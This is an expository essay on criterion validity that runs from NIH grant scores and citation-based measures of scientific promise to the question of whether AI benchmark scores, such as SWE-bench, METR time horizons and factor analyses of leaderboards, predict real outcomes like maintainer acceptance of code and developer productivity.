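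In 2013, Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and colleagues examined the patents and three classes of refereed publication of 563 participants from the top 0.5%, more than thirty years after they had taken the SAT and tests of spatial ability. The two SAT scores explained 10.8% of the variation in these outcomes, and spatial ability explained another 7.6%. This is stronger evidence of incremental validity than any of the results for divergent thinking. Patents and journal publications also have dated records, which, unlike self-reports, don't depend on memory.

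Patents and publications are also flawed criteria. A patent shows that an office accepted a claim to an invention, but many patents are never used and many inventors never apply for one. A chemist at a drug company has more reason to patent than a mathematician at a university. The early scores may also have affected the outcome, since some participants took accelerated courses because they had scored well. This is similar to a supervisor rating an employee's decisions after learning the employee's test score, except that here the score may have improved the work itself.

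Even a test with much higher validity would make many mistakes if the achievement were rare. Suppose 1% of people will make a major invention, and a test flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, the test flags 80 of the 100 future inventors and 990 of the other 9,900 people. So only 80 of the 1,070 people it flags, or about 7.5%, will make a major invention.

Whether this is good enough depends on what happens to the people the test flags. They are 7.5 times as likely to succeed as people picked at random, which could easily justify the cost of a summer course but would not justify giving each of them a laboratory. To be right about half the people it flags and still identify 80 inventors, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of non-inventors. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the test's usefulness, because a test that flagged nobody would classify about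 99% of people correctly, compared with 89.9% for this one.

### Whether grant reviewers can tell which projects will succeed

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, bases its funding decisions on forecasts of this kind. A panel of scientists rates each application on its significance, approach and innovation, and on the investigator's skill and working environment. The NIH converts the panel's average rating into a percentile from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), and its institutes mostly fund applications in that order until the money runs out.

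Danielle Li and Leila Agha reported in 2015 that these scores predict results. They studied 137,215 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. For each one they counted the publications that acknowledged the grant within five years, the citations of those publications up to 2013, and related patents. Reviewers might favour famous applicants, who would get more citations anyway, so Li and Agha compared grants from the same panel and year whose applicants had similar publication records, experience, previous grants and institutions. This comparison tests incremental validity, because it measures what reviewers know beyond the applicant's CV. The table gives the expected change when a grant's score is one standard deviation, or about ten percentile points, worse.

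| Outcome | Change for a score about ten points worse |
|---|---|
| Publications | −7.3% |
| Citations | −14.8% |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | −16.0% |
| Papers in the top 1% | −19.1% |
| Papers in the top 0.1% | −22.1% |
| Patents, direct or through cited papers | −14% |

The grant scores were best at predicting the most cited papers, contrary to the common complaint that panels prefer safe projects. They did not help screen out papers with few citations.

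Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the score explained 0.78% of the variation in productivity, a correlation of about 0.09. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half would have a better score than one from the less-cited half only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

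The two results are compatible. Fang and colleagues also found that each additional percentile point was associated with about 9.6 fewer citations. A funder who chose a thousand grants with a score of 5 rather than 15 could therefore expect roughly 96,000 more citations in total. But the standard deviation between grants in the full sample was 574 citations, so an expected difference of 96 is of very little use in judging a single project. A small average advantage can therefore matter to an agency that funds thousands of projects, even though it hardly helps an applicant judge whether a rejection was deserved.

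The teams also agree that the scores are informative mainly among the top-rated grants. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, which differed little from one another. In Li and Agha's analysis, moving from the 10th percentile to near zero added about 0.05 papers in the top 0.1%, doubling the average, while moving from the 30th to the 20th added almost nothing.

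Restriction of range accounts for some of the low correlation. Percentiles across all applications have a standard deviation of about 29, compared with 5.6 among the grants that Fang and colleagues kept. Thorndike's correction would raise the correlation from 0.09 to about 0.4, but that figure is not believable because the correction assumes that citations fall linearly with percentile across the full range. At 9.6 citations per percentile point, expected citations would reach zero at around the 45th percentile and be negative for worse scores. Peer review probably predicts citations better over the full range than 0.09 suggests, but nobody can work out how much better from funded grants alone.

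Fang and colleagues give two other reasons for caution. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while competition pushed funded scores towards zero, so newer grants would have better scores and more citations even if reviewers had no foresight. This could inflate their own correlation but not Li and Agha's main result, which compares grants from the same year. The second reason applies to both results. The NIH often cuts the budgets of projects it funds despite poor scores, which may reduce their output, so the score may partly cause the outcome it seems to predict.

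Two earlier studies, one of more than 400 renewal applications and one of 1,492 grants, found no correlation between scores and productivity, though the smaller one could easily have missed a correlation of 0.09. Fang and colleagues concluded that the NIH might save effort by identifying the top 20% of applications and choosing among them at random or by its own priorities. The results for scores near zero suggest that reviewers can pick out a few of the strongest proposals, so funding those directly and drawing lots for the rest of the top 20% would fit the evidence better than a lottery for the whole group.

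Neither analysis shows what happened to the ideas that panels rejected. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that panels systematically turn down high-potential work, because better scores went with more influential papers among funded grants. But they found that the roughly 1% of grants with scores worse than 50 did better than their scores would suggest. Programme officers had funded these as exceptions, so they are not typical of rejected proposals, but they show that panels miss some good ones.

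### Papers that wake up late

If citations are counted up to 2013, work funded by a 1980 grant has had over thirty years to be cited, while work funded by a 2008 grant has had only five. How much this matters depends on how common late recognition is. Anthony van Raan, who coined the term "sleeping beauty" in 2004 for papers recognised late, found that they made up about 0.01% of the papers published in a year, according to *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* in the magazine Works in Progress. That estimate depends on the thresholds he chose for how long a paper must go with few citations, how few it may have in that time and how many it must get afterwards.

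Ke and colleagues replaced these cut-offs with a single number, the beauty coefficient B. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year. Then, for each year, they take the gap between the line and the paper's actual citations:

B = sum over years, up to the peak, of (line − actual citations) / max(1, actual citations)

Suppose a paper gets no citations until its peak year, ten years after publication, when it gets 20. The line rises by two citations a year, and the yearly gaps between it and the paper's citations (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18) add up to a B of 90. If the paper instead goes uncited until the same peak twenty years after publication, B is 190. A paper whose citations rise steadily to the peak has a B of 0, because its citations follow the line. Pearson's paper has a B of 3,978.

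Most papers have low values, and no gap in the values separates ordinary papers from sleeping beauties, so Ke and colleagues say that sleeping beauties are not exceptional. This describes the shape of the distribution and doesn't mean that any given paper is likely to have a long sleep. They also left out papers with no citations, which were about 36% of the 35 million in the database. Filippo Radicchi, a co-author, told Nature in 2015 that a paper still uncited after ten years would probably stay that way.

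For about 80% of the thousand papers with the highest B, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. This finding is more useful for choosing a criterion, because experts in a paper's own field may have judged its value to that field correctly and still have had no way to foresee its value elsewhere.

### Novel work and short citation windows

Late recognition does more harm if it falls mainly on novel work than if it is random. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) examined whether it does in *Bias against Novelty in Science*. They measured a paper's novelty by finding pairs of journals in its references that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. Each new pair adds 1 minus the similarity of the two journals to the paper's score. Journals are more similar the more scientists cite them alongside the same other journals, so combining distant fields counts for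 more than combining neighbouring ones.

One of their examples is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who put a machine for slicing tissue inside an electron microscope to photograph a block of brain layer by layer. The paper cites 19 indexed journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine of the pairs were new, which gave the paper a novelty score of 5.79, in the top 1% of its field. The paper has helped researchers who are trying to map the brain's connections, but it did not reach the top 1% of biology papers by citations until 2012.

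Wang and colleagues applied the measure to 661,643 articles from 2001 and followed their citations for 15 years. Only 11% made any new combination. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and compared these papers with similar ones that had no new combinations:

- The odds of being among the top 1% by citations were 57% higher after 15 years. When they counted only the first year or two, highly novel papers were less likely to be there.
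- The odds of being in the least-cited 10% rather than the middle 80% were 15% higher, so novel work also failed more often.
- The odds of being among the most cited by other fields were 95% higher. In the paper's own field there was no significant advantage even after 15 years.
- The journals that published them had impact factors about 17% lower than expected.

A 57% increase in odds would raise a 1% chance of a major success to about 1.6%, so novelty is a poor way to pick individual winners. But the bias in short citation windows is a serious problem for anyone validating a test of scientific promise. An investigator who counted citations after two years would rate a test that favours conventional work more highly, and might discard one that identifies novel work. A reliability check would not reveal the mistake, because two-year counts are easy to repeat exactly.

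The novelty measure relies partly on hindsight. To avoid trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues counted a new pair of journals only if another paper reused it within three years. This excluded combinations that nobody took up, which may make novelty look more successful than it is. They did check how much their main results depended on such choices. They also cite an analysis by Azoulay and colleagues in which papers with unusual combinations of medical subject terms received citations from a wider range of fields but fewer citations overall. The evidence that novel papers receive more citations in the long run is therefore weaker than the evidence that their influence spreads more widely.

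Reviewers may be biased against novel work, as short-term citation counts are. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Boudreau and others, who found that evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. If panels mark down novel proposals and investigators check the panels' scores against early citations, the two will agree partly because both undervalue novelty.

A longer citation window does not fix every problem with citation counts. A citation shows that another author mentioned a paper, but that author may have been criticising it, following a convention or crediting someone well known. Counts do not measure whether a result is correct or whether anyone outside research uses it. They also depend on which journals the database covers. Four of the fifteen papers with the highest B in Ke and colleagues' list appeared in *Physical Review*. Three of those four were not among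 the top papers when the team counted only citations from the American Physical Society's own journals, apparently because most of their citations came from other journals. Li and Agha would have preferred to link grants to patients' health and survival, but found such measures too difficult to construct.

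## Benchmark scores checked against other benchmark scores

People who validate AI benchmarks tend to use scores on other benchmarks as the criterion because those scores are available immediately. A scientist's citations take years to accumulate, and an AI model would be obsolete long before then. Only 53.4% of the 445 benchmarks in a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models (cited in Zhu, 2026, *One Capability or Many?*). Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, observe that people now compare models mainly through press releases and company blog posts, in which model developers highlight benchmarks they choose themselves.

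Another benchmark can be a useful criterion. If two tests of scientific reasoning ranked models in unrelated orders, at least one of them would be unreliable or measuring something else. Agreement is harder to interpret, since it may occur because both benchmarks measure the skill, both use multiple-choice questions, or newer models do better on almost everything.

### One factor behind most of the scores

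Factor analysis estimates a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many scores. In a master's thesis at Oxford, Ryan Kearns applied it to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and larger models scored higher on it. When Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between test items fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

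Zhu ran a similar analysis on a leaderboard from the company Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning or effort setting. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools, such as handling a bank customer's request. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measured anything that the other eight did not. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, so the main results come from these.

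The benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another. Zhu decided before the analysis to keep a factor only if it explained more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The first factor passed easily. The second fell short, explaining about as much as a single benchmark would on its own (0.91, against a threshold of 1.57), so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. Adjusting for release date reduced this to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the reduction ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, which is too wide to tell how much of the factor is a time trend.

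Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. With ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the weights small, a simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average lowered the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). With two methods based on decision trees, three factors did worse than the simple average, raising the error by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting.

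The linear result deserves more weight, because the tree methods also predicted less well from the simple average, and 96 cases are few for such flexible methods. But it does not show that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. Using three factors also improved the prediction of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The predictors for each hidden economic benchmark also included the other three economic benchmarks. A stricter test would hide all four at once.

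Release date and model size alone explained 46% of the variance in the economic scores. A benchmark that explains half the variance in another may therefore add little to what a buyer could learn from a model's release date and size.

None of these analyses used a real economic outcome, such as hours saved, money earned, or whether an employer accepted the work. They tested how well some benchmarks predict others, and Zhu notes that they leave open whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks. For coding benchmarks, a more direct criterion would be whether people accept and use the software that a model writes.

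### What the labels on benchmarks mean

If benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing, their scores should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on benchmarks that have other labels (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested both requirements by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They gave each benchmark one of eleven labels, four for capabilities (such as reasoning and knowledge) and seven for safety (such as bias and refusal of harmful requests). They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because the top models barely outscored the typical model and four because the rankings seemed to depend on whether models followed the answer format.

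Capability benchmarks agreed with other benchmarks of the same skill but mostly failed to distinguish that skill from others. Reasoning benchmarks, for example, often agreed as closely with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in individual answers. They hid some answers and predicted them using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores improved the predictions no more for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect real differences, since separate scores helped much more when refusal was paired with over-refusal (the tendency to turn down harmless requests).

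Safety benchmarks often failed the first requirement, because correlations between benchmarks with the same label were frequently near zero or negative for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. In one example from BBQ, a bias benchmark, the model is given only the information that Maria and John often go to the gym together, followed by the question of who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly. Consistent with this, BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

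Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the benchmarks shared a label and whether they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free responses graded by a language model. Sharing a format had about twice the weight of sharing a label (0.275 against 0.138). When the researchers reduced format to whether a language model did the grading, its weight rose to 0.526 and the label's weight fell to slightly below zero. Scores on two benchmarks of research ability could therefore correlate mainly because a language model graded both.

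The labels were broad. "Reasoning" covered school mathematics, law-school admission questions and matching records in a database, so it is not surprising that the results did not separate it from "knowledge". Desai and colleagues also compared the labels without first removing the general factor, which may have hidden differences between them.

Two benchmarks in Zhu's set, SciCode and CritPt, come closer to research. SciCode tests scientific programming, and CritPt consists of frontier physics problems. When Zhu adjusted for release date and extracted three factors, SciCode loaded mainly on the same factor as GPQA, the multiple-choice science benchmark, while CritPt dominated a different factor. This may mean that research ability has several parts, but most models scored close to zero on CritPt, so a few strong models could have produced the pattern. Zhu's own rule for choosing the number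 of factors also supported only one.

### Predicting tasks closer to everyday use

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, aimed to test criterion validity directly. They tested 23 models from six families on four well-known benchmarks of commonsense reasoning and a revised version of each, meant to correct known flaws. Their criterion was performance on eight tasks that should require common sense, such as working out what a misinformed character believes, recognising sarcasm, and following the physical effects of a series of actions. They also included three benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and science to check whether any agreement only reflected general ability.

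The commonsense benchmarks predicted accuracy on two of the eight tasks fairly well when Gevers and Daelemans fitted a prediction to five model families and applied it to the sixth. For the false-belief task, model size and the three control benchmarks alone predicted accuracy worse than guessing the average, but adding commonsense scores raised the share of variance explained to 48%. For the physical-effects task, adding them raised the share from about 4% to 45%. For sarcasm and a set of 31 questions about social situations, every version of the prediction was worse than guessing the average.

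Across all the pairs, benchmarks correlated no more closely with tasks on their own subject, such as social reasoning, than with tasks on other subjects. Physical reasoning came closest to the expected pattern. The revised benchmarks predicted task performance no better overall than the originals, and one did much worse. The original WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, while a paraphrased version had a correlation of 0.35.

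Choosing a model by these benchmarks would often have led to a bad choice. On average, a model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places. With 23 models, the average difference between two unrelated rankings would be about 7.7 places.

Part of the weakness comes from the criterion. A score of 50% on 31 questions has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the criterion scores would be noisy even if the benchmark were perfect. But the eight tasks are also sets of test questions, and Gevers and Daelemans scored them the same way as the benchmarks, by comparing the probabilities a model gave to each possible answer. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that a shared format raises correlations, so the benchmarks could agree even less with how well models perform in actual use.

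### Too few models and a shared trend

Zhu describes another 2026 study, in which Wan and colleagues compared how well occupational and general benchmarks predict performance on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. The occupational benchmarks predicted it as well or better in most comparisons, but the study had only ten models. With so few, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.95, and a correlation of 0.60 has an interval of about −0.05 to 0.89. Testing two benchmarks on the same models makes the comparison somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, but ten models would rarely be enough to tell which benchmark predicts better.

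Adding models narrows the confidence interval around a correlation less than their number suggests, because developers release models in families that share training data and methods. For 23 independent models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.80 would be 0.58 to 0.91. If the models came from six families and those in each family were nearly identical, the data would be closer to six observations, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.98. The true uncertainty in a study like Gevers and Daelemans's lies between these extremes. They found that no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task remained statistically significant after they controlled for size, family and general ability. With so few models, the lack of significance is weak evidence that the benchmarks add no information beyond those three factors.

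A shared time trend can produce a high correlation even in a large sample. Suppose that a benchmark and a real outcome each correlate 0.85 with release date and 0.80 with each other. The partial correlation, which holds release date constant, is

(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.0775 / 0.2775 ≈ 0.28

Among models released at the same time, the benchmark would explain only about 8% of the variance in the outcome, even though it looks like an excellent predictor.

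Real benchmarks may be less affected than this example. On Zhu's leaderboard, the main factor correlated at about 0.69 with release date. If two benchmarks each correlated that strongly with date and had the average correlation of 0.79 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for date would be about 0.60.

Whether to hold the models' release date constant depends on the decision being made. Newer models score higher partly because they are better, and someone forecasting next year's models can use that trend. A company choosing between two models released this month cannot use the trend, so it needs to know how well the benchmark separates models of the same age.

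### What rankings can still tell us

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks but argues that their rankings have been surprisingly reliable. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he cites ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that drove much of the progress in AI in the 2010s. Models that ranked higher on ImageNet usually ranked higher on other image datasets too. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that the useful product of a benchmark is the ranking, not the score.

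Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, cites similar evidence from Recht and colleagues, who built a new test set for ImageNet in 2019. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set, but their ranking hardly changed. Koyejo, one of Desai's co-authors, argues that a benchmark can therefore guide developers towards better models without showing that any model is ready for use. A misleading benchmark may waste a developer's training run, but a regulator who relies on one may expose the public to an unsafe system.

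This evidence is strong for image recognition, but it does not settle whether a language model's rank on a test predicts its rank at research. Recht and colleagues changed the pictures but kept the task. ImageNot retrained every design on the new data, so it showed that good designs still do well after retraining, but not that a finished model will do well at something new.

Hardt thinks rankings of language models are less dependable. Developers train the models on huge collections of internet text, and a weaker model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the strongest ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026),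 Hardt sees benchmarks as fundamentally broken but fixable.

Hardt thinks the most serious problem is that models are starting to outperform the people who evaluate them. Developers can use other models as judges, but these are biased in their own favour. Statisticians can correct the bias with a small number of human judgments. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction can at most halve the number of human judgments needed. An evaluator who needed 200 expert reviews of research papers would still need at least 100.

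## Coding benchmarks and software that people accept and use

Researchers have compared AI scores with outcomes outside the test more often for programming than for any other skill. Programmers leave dated records of what they wrote, who approved it and when it reached users, so researchers can choose among several criteria. A change to a program may pass its tests, win approval from the project's maintainers, save its author time, become part of a published release, and attract users. Each criterion is closer than the one before to what makes software valuable, and the measured benefit of AI mostly shrinks from each to the next.

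Much of this work happens on GitHub, a website where developers keep projects in folders called repositories. Developers propose a change to a project by submitting a pull request, which contains the change and a short description. If a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, approves the request, someone merges the change into the main version of the code.

### What it means to pass the tests

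SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, edits the code, and passes if the edited program passes a set of tests. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, 93 developers screened the problems for unclear descriptions and unsuitable tests, with three developers checking each problem. Epoch AI nevertheless estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Scores also depend on the software that lets a model read and edit files. When Epoch AI upgraded this software in February 2026, models scored significantly higher.

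That same month, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, all of which models often failed, had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

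OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents inspected these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

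Some faults lowered scores because working code failed tests for details that the instructions never mentioned. Others could have raised scores because the tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70% without the broken ones, so the top model must have passed at least a third of those. It may have done so because of weak tests, good guesses or memory of the original solutions. OpenAI examined only the flagged tasks closely, so it could have missed faults in the other 445.

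If scores on such a benchmark agreed poorly with a real outcome, an investigator could not simply blame the outcome measure, as the OSS psychologists tended to do, because the benchmark might be the less reliable of the two.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* ("PR" is short for pull request). METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 code changes for 95 of the benchmark's problems, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In the main analysis, METR used the maintainers' decisions only for changes that had passed the tests and counted all the others as rejected.

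METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers had to accept it or request revisions, give their main reason, and estimate how close it was to being acceptable.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this figure as the best score anyone could expect from such reviewers and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and that maintainers accepted their changes on about 23%.

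Like the correction for attenuation, the adjustment is meant to remove the effect of an unreliable criterion. It assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code. The baseline is also imprecise, and METR's standard error does not account for this. With 47 changes, the 95% confidence interval around 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, and this uncertainty alone would allow a gap of anywhere from 16 to 29 points.

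Many of the rejected changes worked but were badly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the program or failed to fix the problem, despite passing the tests. The rejected human changes seem to have had smaller faults, since maintainers rated the human changes 90% of the way to acceptable on average. Even when METR counted any change at least 80% of the way to acceptable as a success, the models' adjusted scores were only about half their test scores.

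One objection is that the models had a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. The 47 human changes were finished versions that projects had already approved. METR accepts this objection and does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The result applies to first drafts, and better instructions or a round of feedback might have fixed many of them.

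The models are also old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and METR's *Notes* list no repeat of the study with later models. The gap between test scores and acceptance may have narrowed since, because the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in reducing code-quality faults, which the tests miss. Within the study, however, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. That difference was not significant at the 5% level, and it fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that were the best available when released.

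OpenAI's audit also raises the possibility that METR undercounted the models' acceptable solutions. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 27 problems and found one where the tests had rejected a valid solution. But if 16% of all the problems have tests that reject correct code, and maintainers would have accepted the models' changes on half of those problems, the adjusted acceptance rate would rise by about 12 points, which would halve the gap. This estimate is probably too high, since some of the models' solutions to those problems were surely wrong.

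### What a time horizon measures

METR is better known for its time horizons, which express a model's ability as a length of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as human time rises. METR (2026) gives the formula for reading a horizon off the curve at any success rate p:

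time horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours, the model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes when β is 1 and 7.5 minutes when β is 0.5.

Human time is easier to understand than a percentage of test questions, and it puts models from different years on one scale. But the human times come from the same tasks the models attempt, so they do not provide an outcome outside the test. A two-hour horizon is a test score expressed in human time. It does not mean the model can work alone for two hours, and it is no evidence that the model can do two hours of someone's job.

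METR gives several reasons why a job would be harder than its tasks. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, while most paid work depends on other people and on goals that no program can score. METR's professionals were also new to the code they worked on, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time. METR also found that agents, meaning models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal, did worse on messier tasks.

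Human time is also a rough measure of difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR does not model how much difficulty varies among tasks of similar length. It also finds that several growth curves fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts.

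The choice of tasks affects the results too. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates, and since May it has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are not long enough. Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original work, wrote in a clarification for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

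The merge study is the closest thing to an outside check. METR computed horizons for the same five models on the same SWE-bench problems, first counting a solution as a success if it passed the tests, and then if a maintainer accepted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes by the first standard and 8 minutes by the second. The order of the models also changed, with GPT-5 going from the second-longest horizon by the tests, at 39 minutes, to a tie for the shortest by the maintainers' decisions, at 2 minutes. The rank correlation between the two sets of horizons is about 0.46, but five models are far too few to estimate a correlation, and METR warns that these horizons are unstable. Still, the results don't support the hope that models will keep their rank under maintainer review even if their scores change.

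### Whether AI makes developers faster

A model that writes unacceptable first drafts might still save a developer time. METR tested this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each one. This design measures uplift, which is how much access to an AI system improves people's results.

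In METR's first trial, developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to its report on a second trial (METR, 2026). The developers had thought that AI was making them faster. At the time, the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help. That score did not measure the time a developer would spend explaining a task to the model, waiting, and checking or repairing what it wrote.

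That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR started the second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

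METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks that they would not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI would have made the most difference.

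Time was also becoming a worse criterion. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long the first task had taken. Others said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment, and estimates a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. METR believes that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this as much on conversations with them as on the data.

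### When merged changes become the target

Companies have much more data than any trial, but the people who produce it are trying to please their managers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at that company from January 2024 to April 2026.

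The company reached its goal after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI and kept rising with use, to 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026. The developers chose when to start, and other statistical methods gave average effects from 14% to 42%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

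The engineers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. But He and colleagues caution that none of their checks measured what the added code accomplished.

Meanwhile, the approval process changed. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers checked 84%, up from about 19%. A merged pull request in 2026 was therefore weaker evidence of good code than one in 2024, because a person was less likely to have read it closely. The share of pull requests that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reversals would not reveal code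 that works today and is difficult to maintain.

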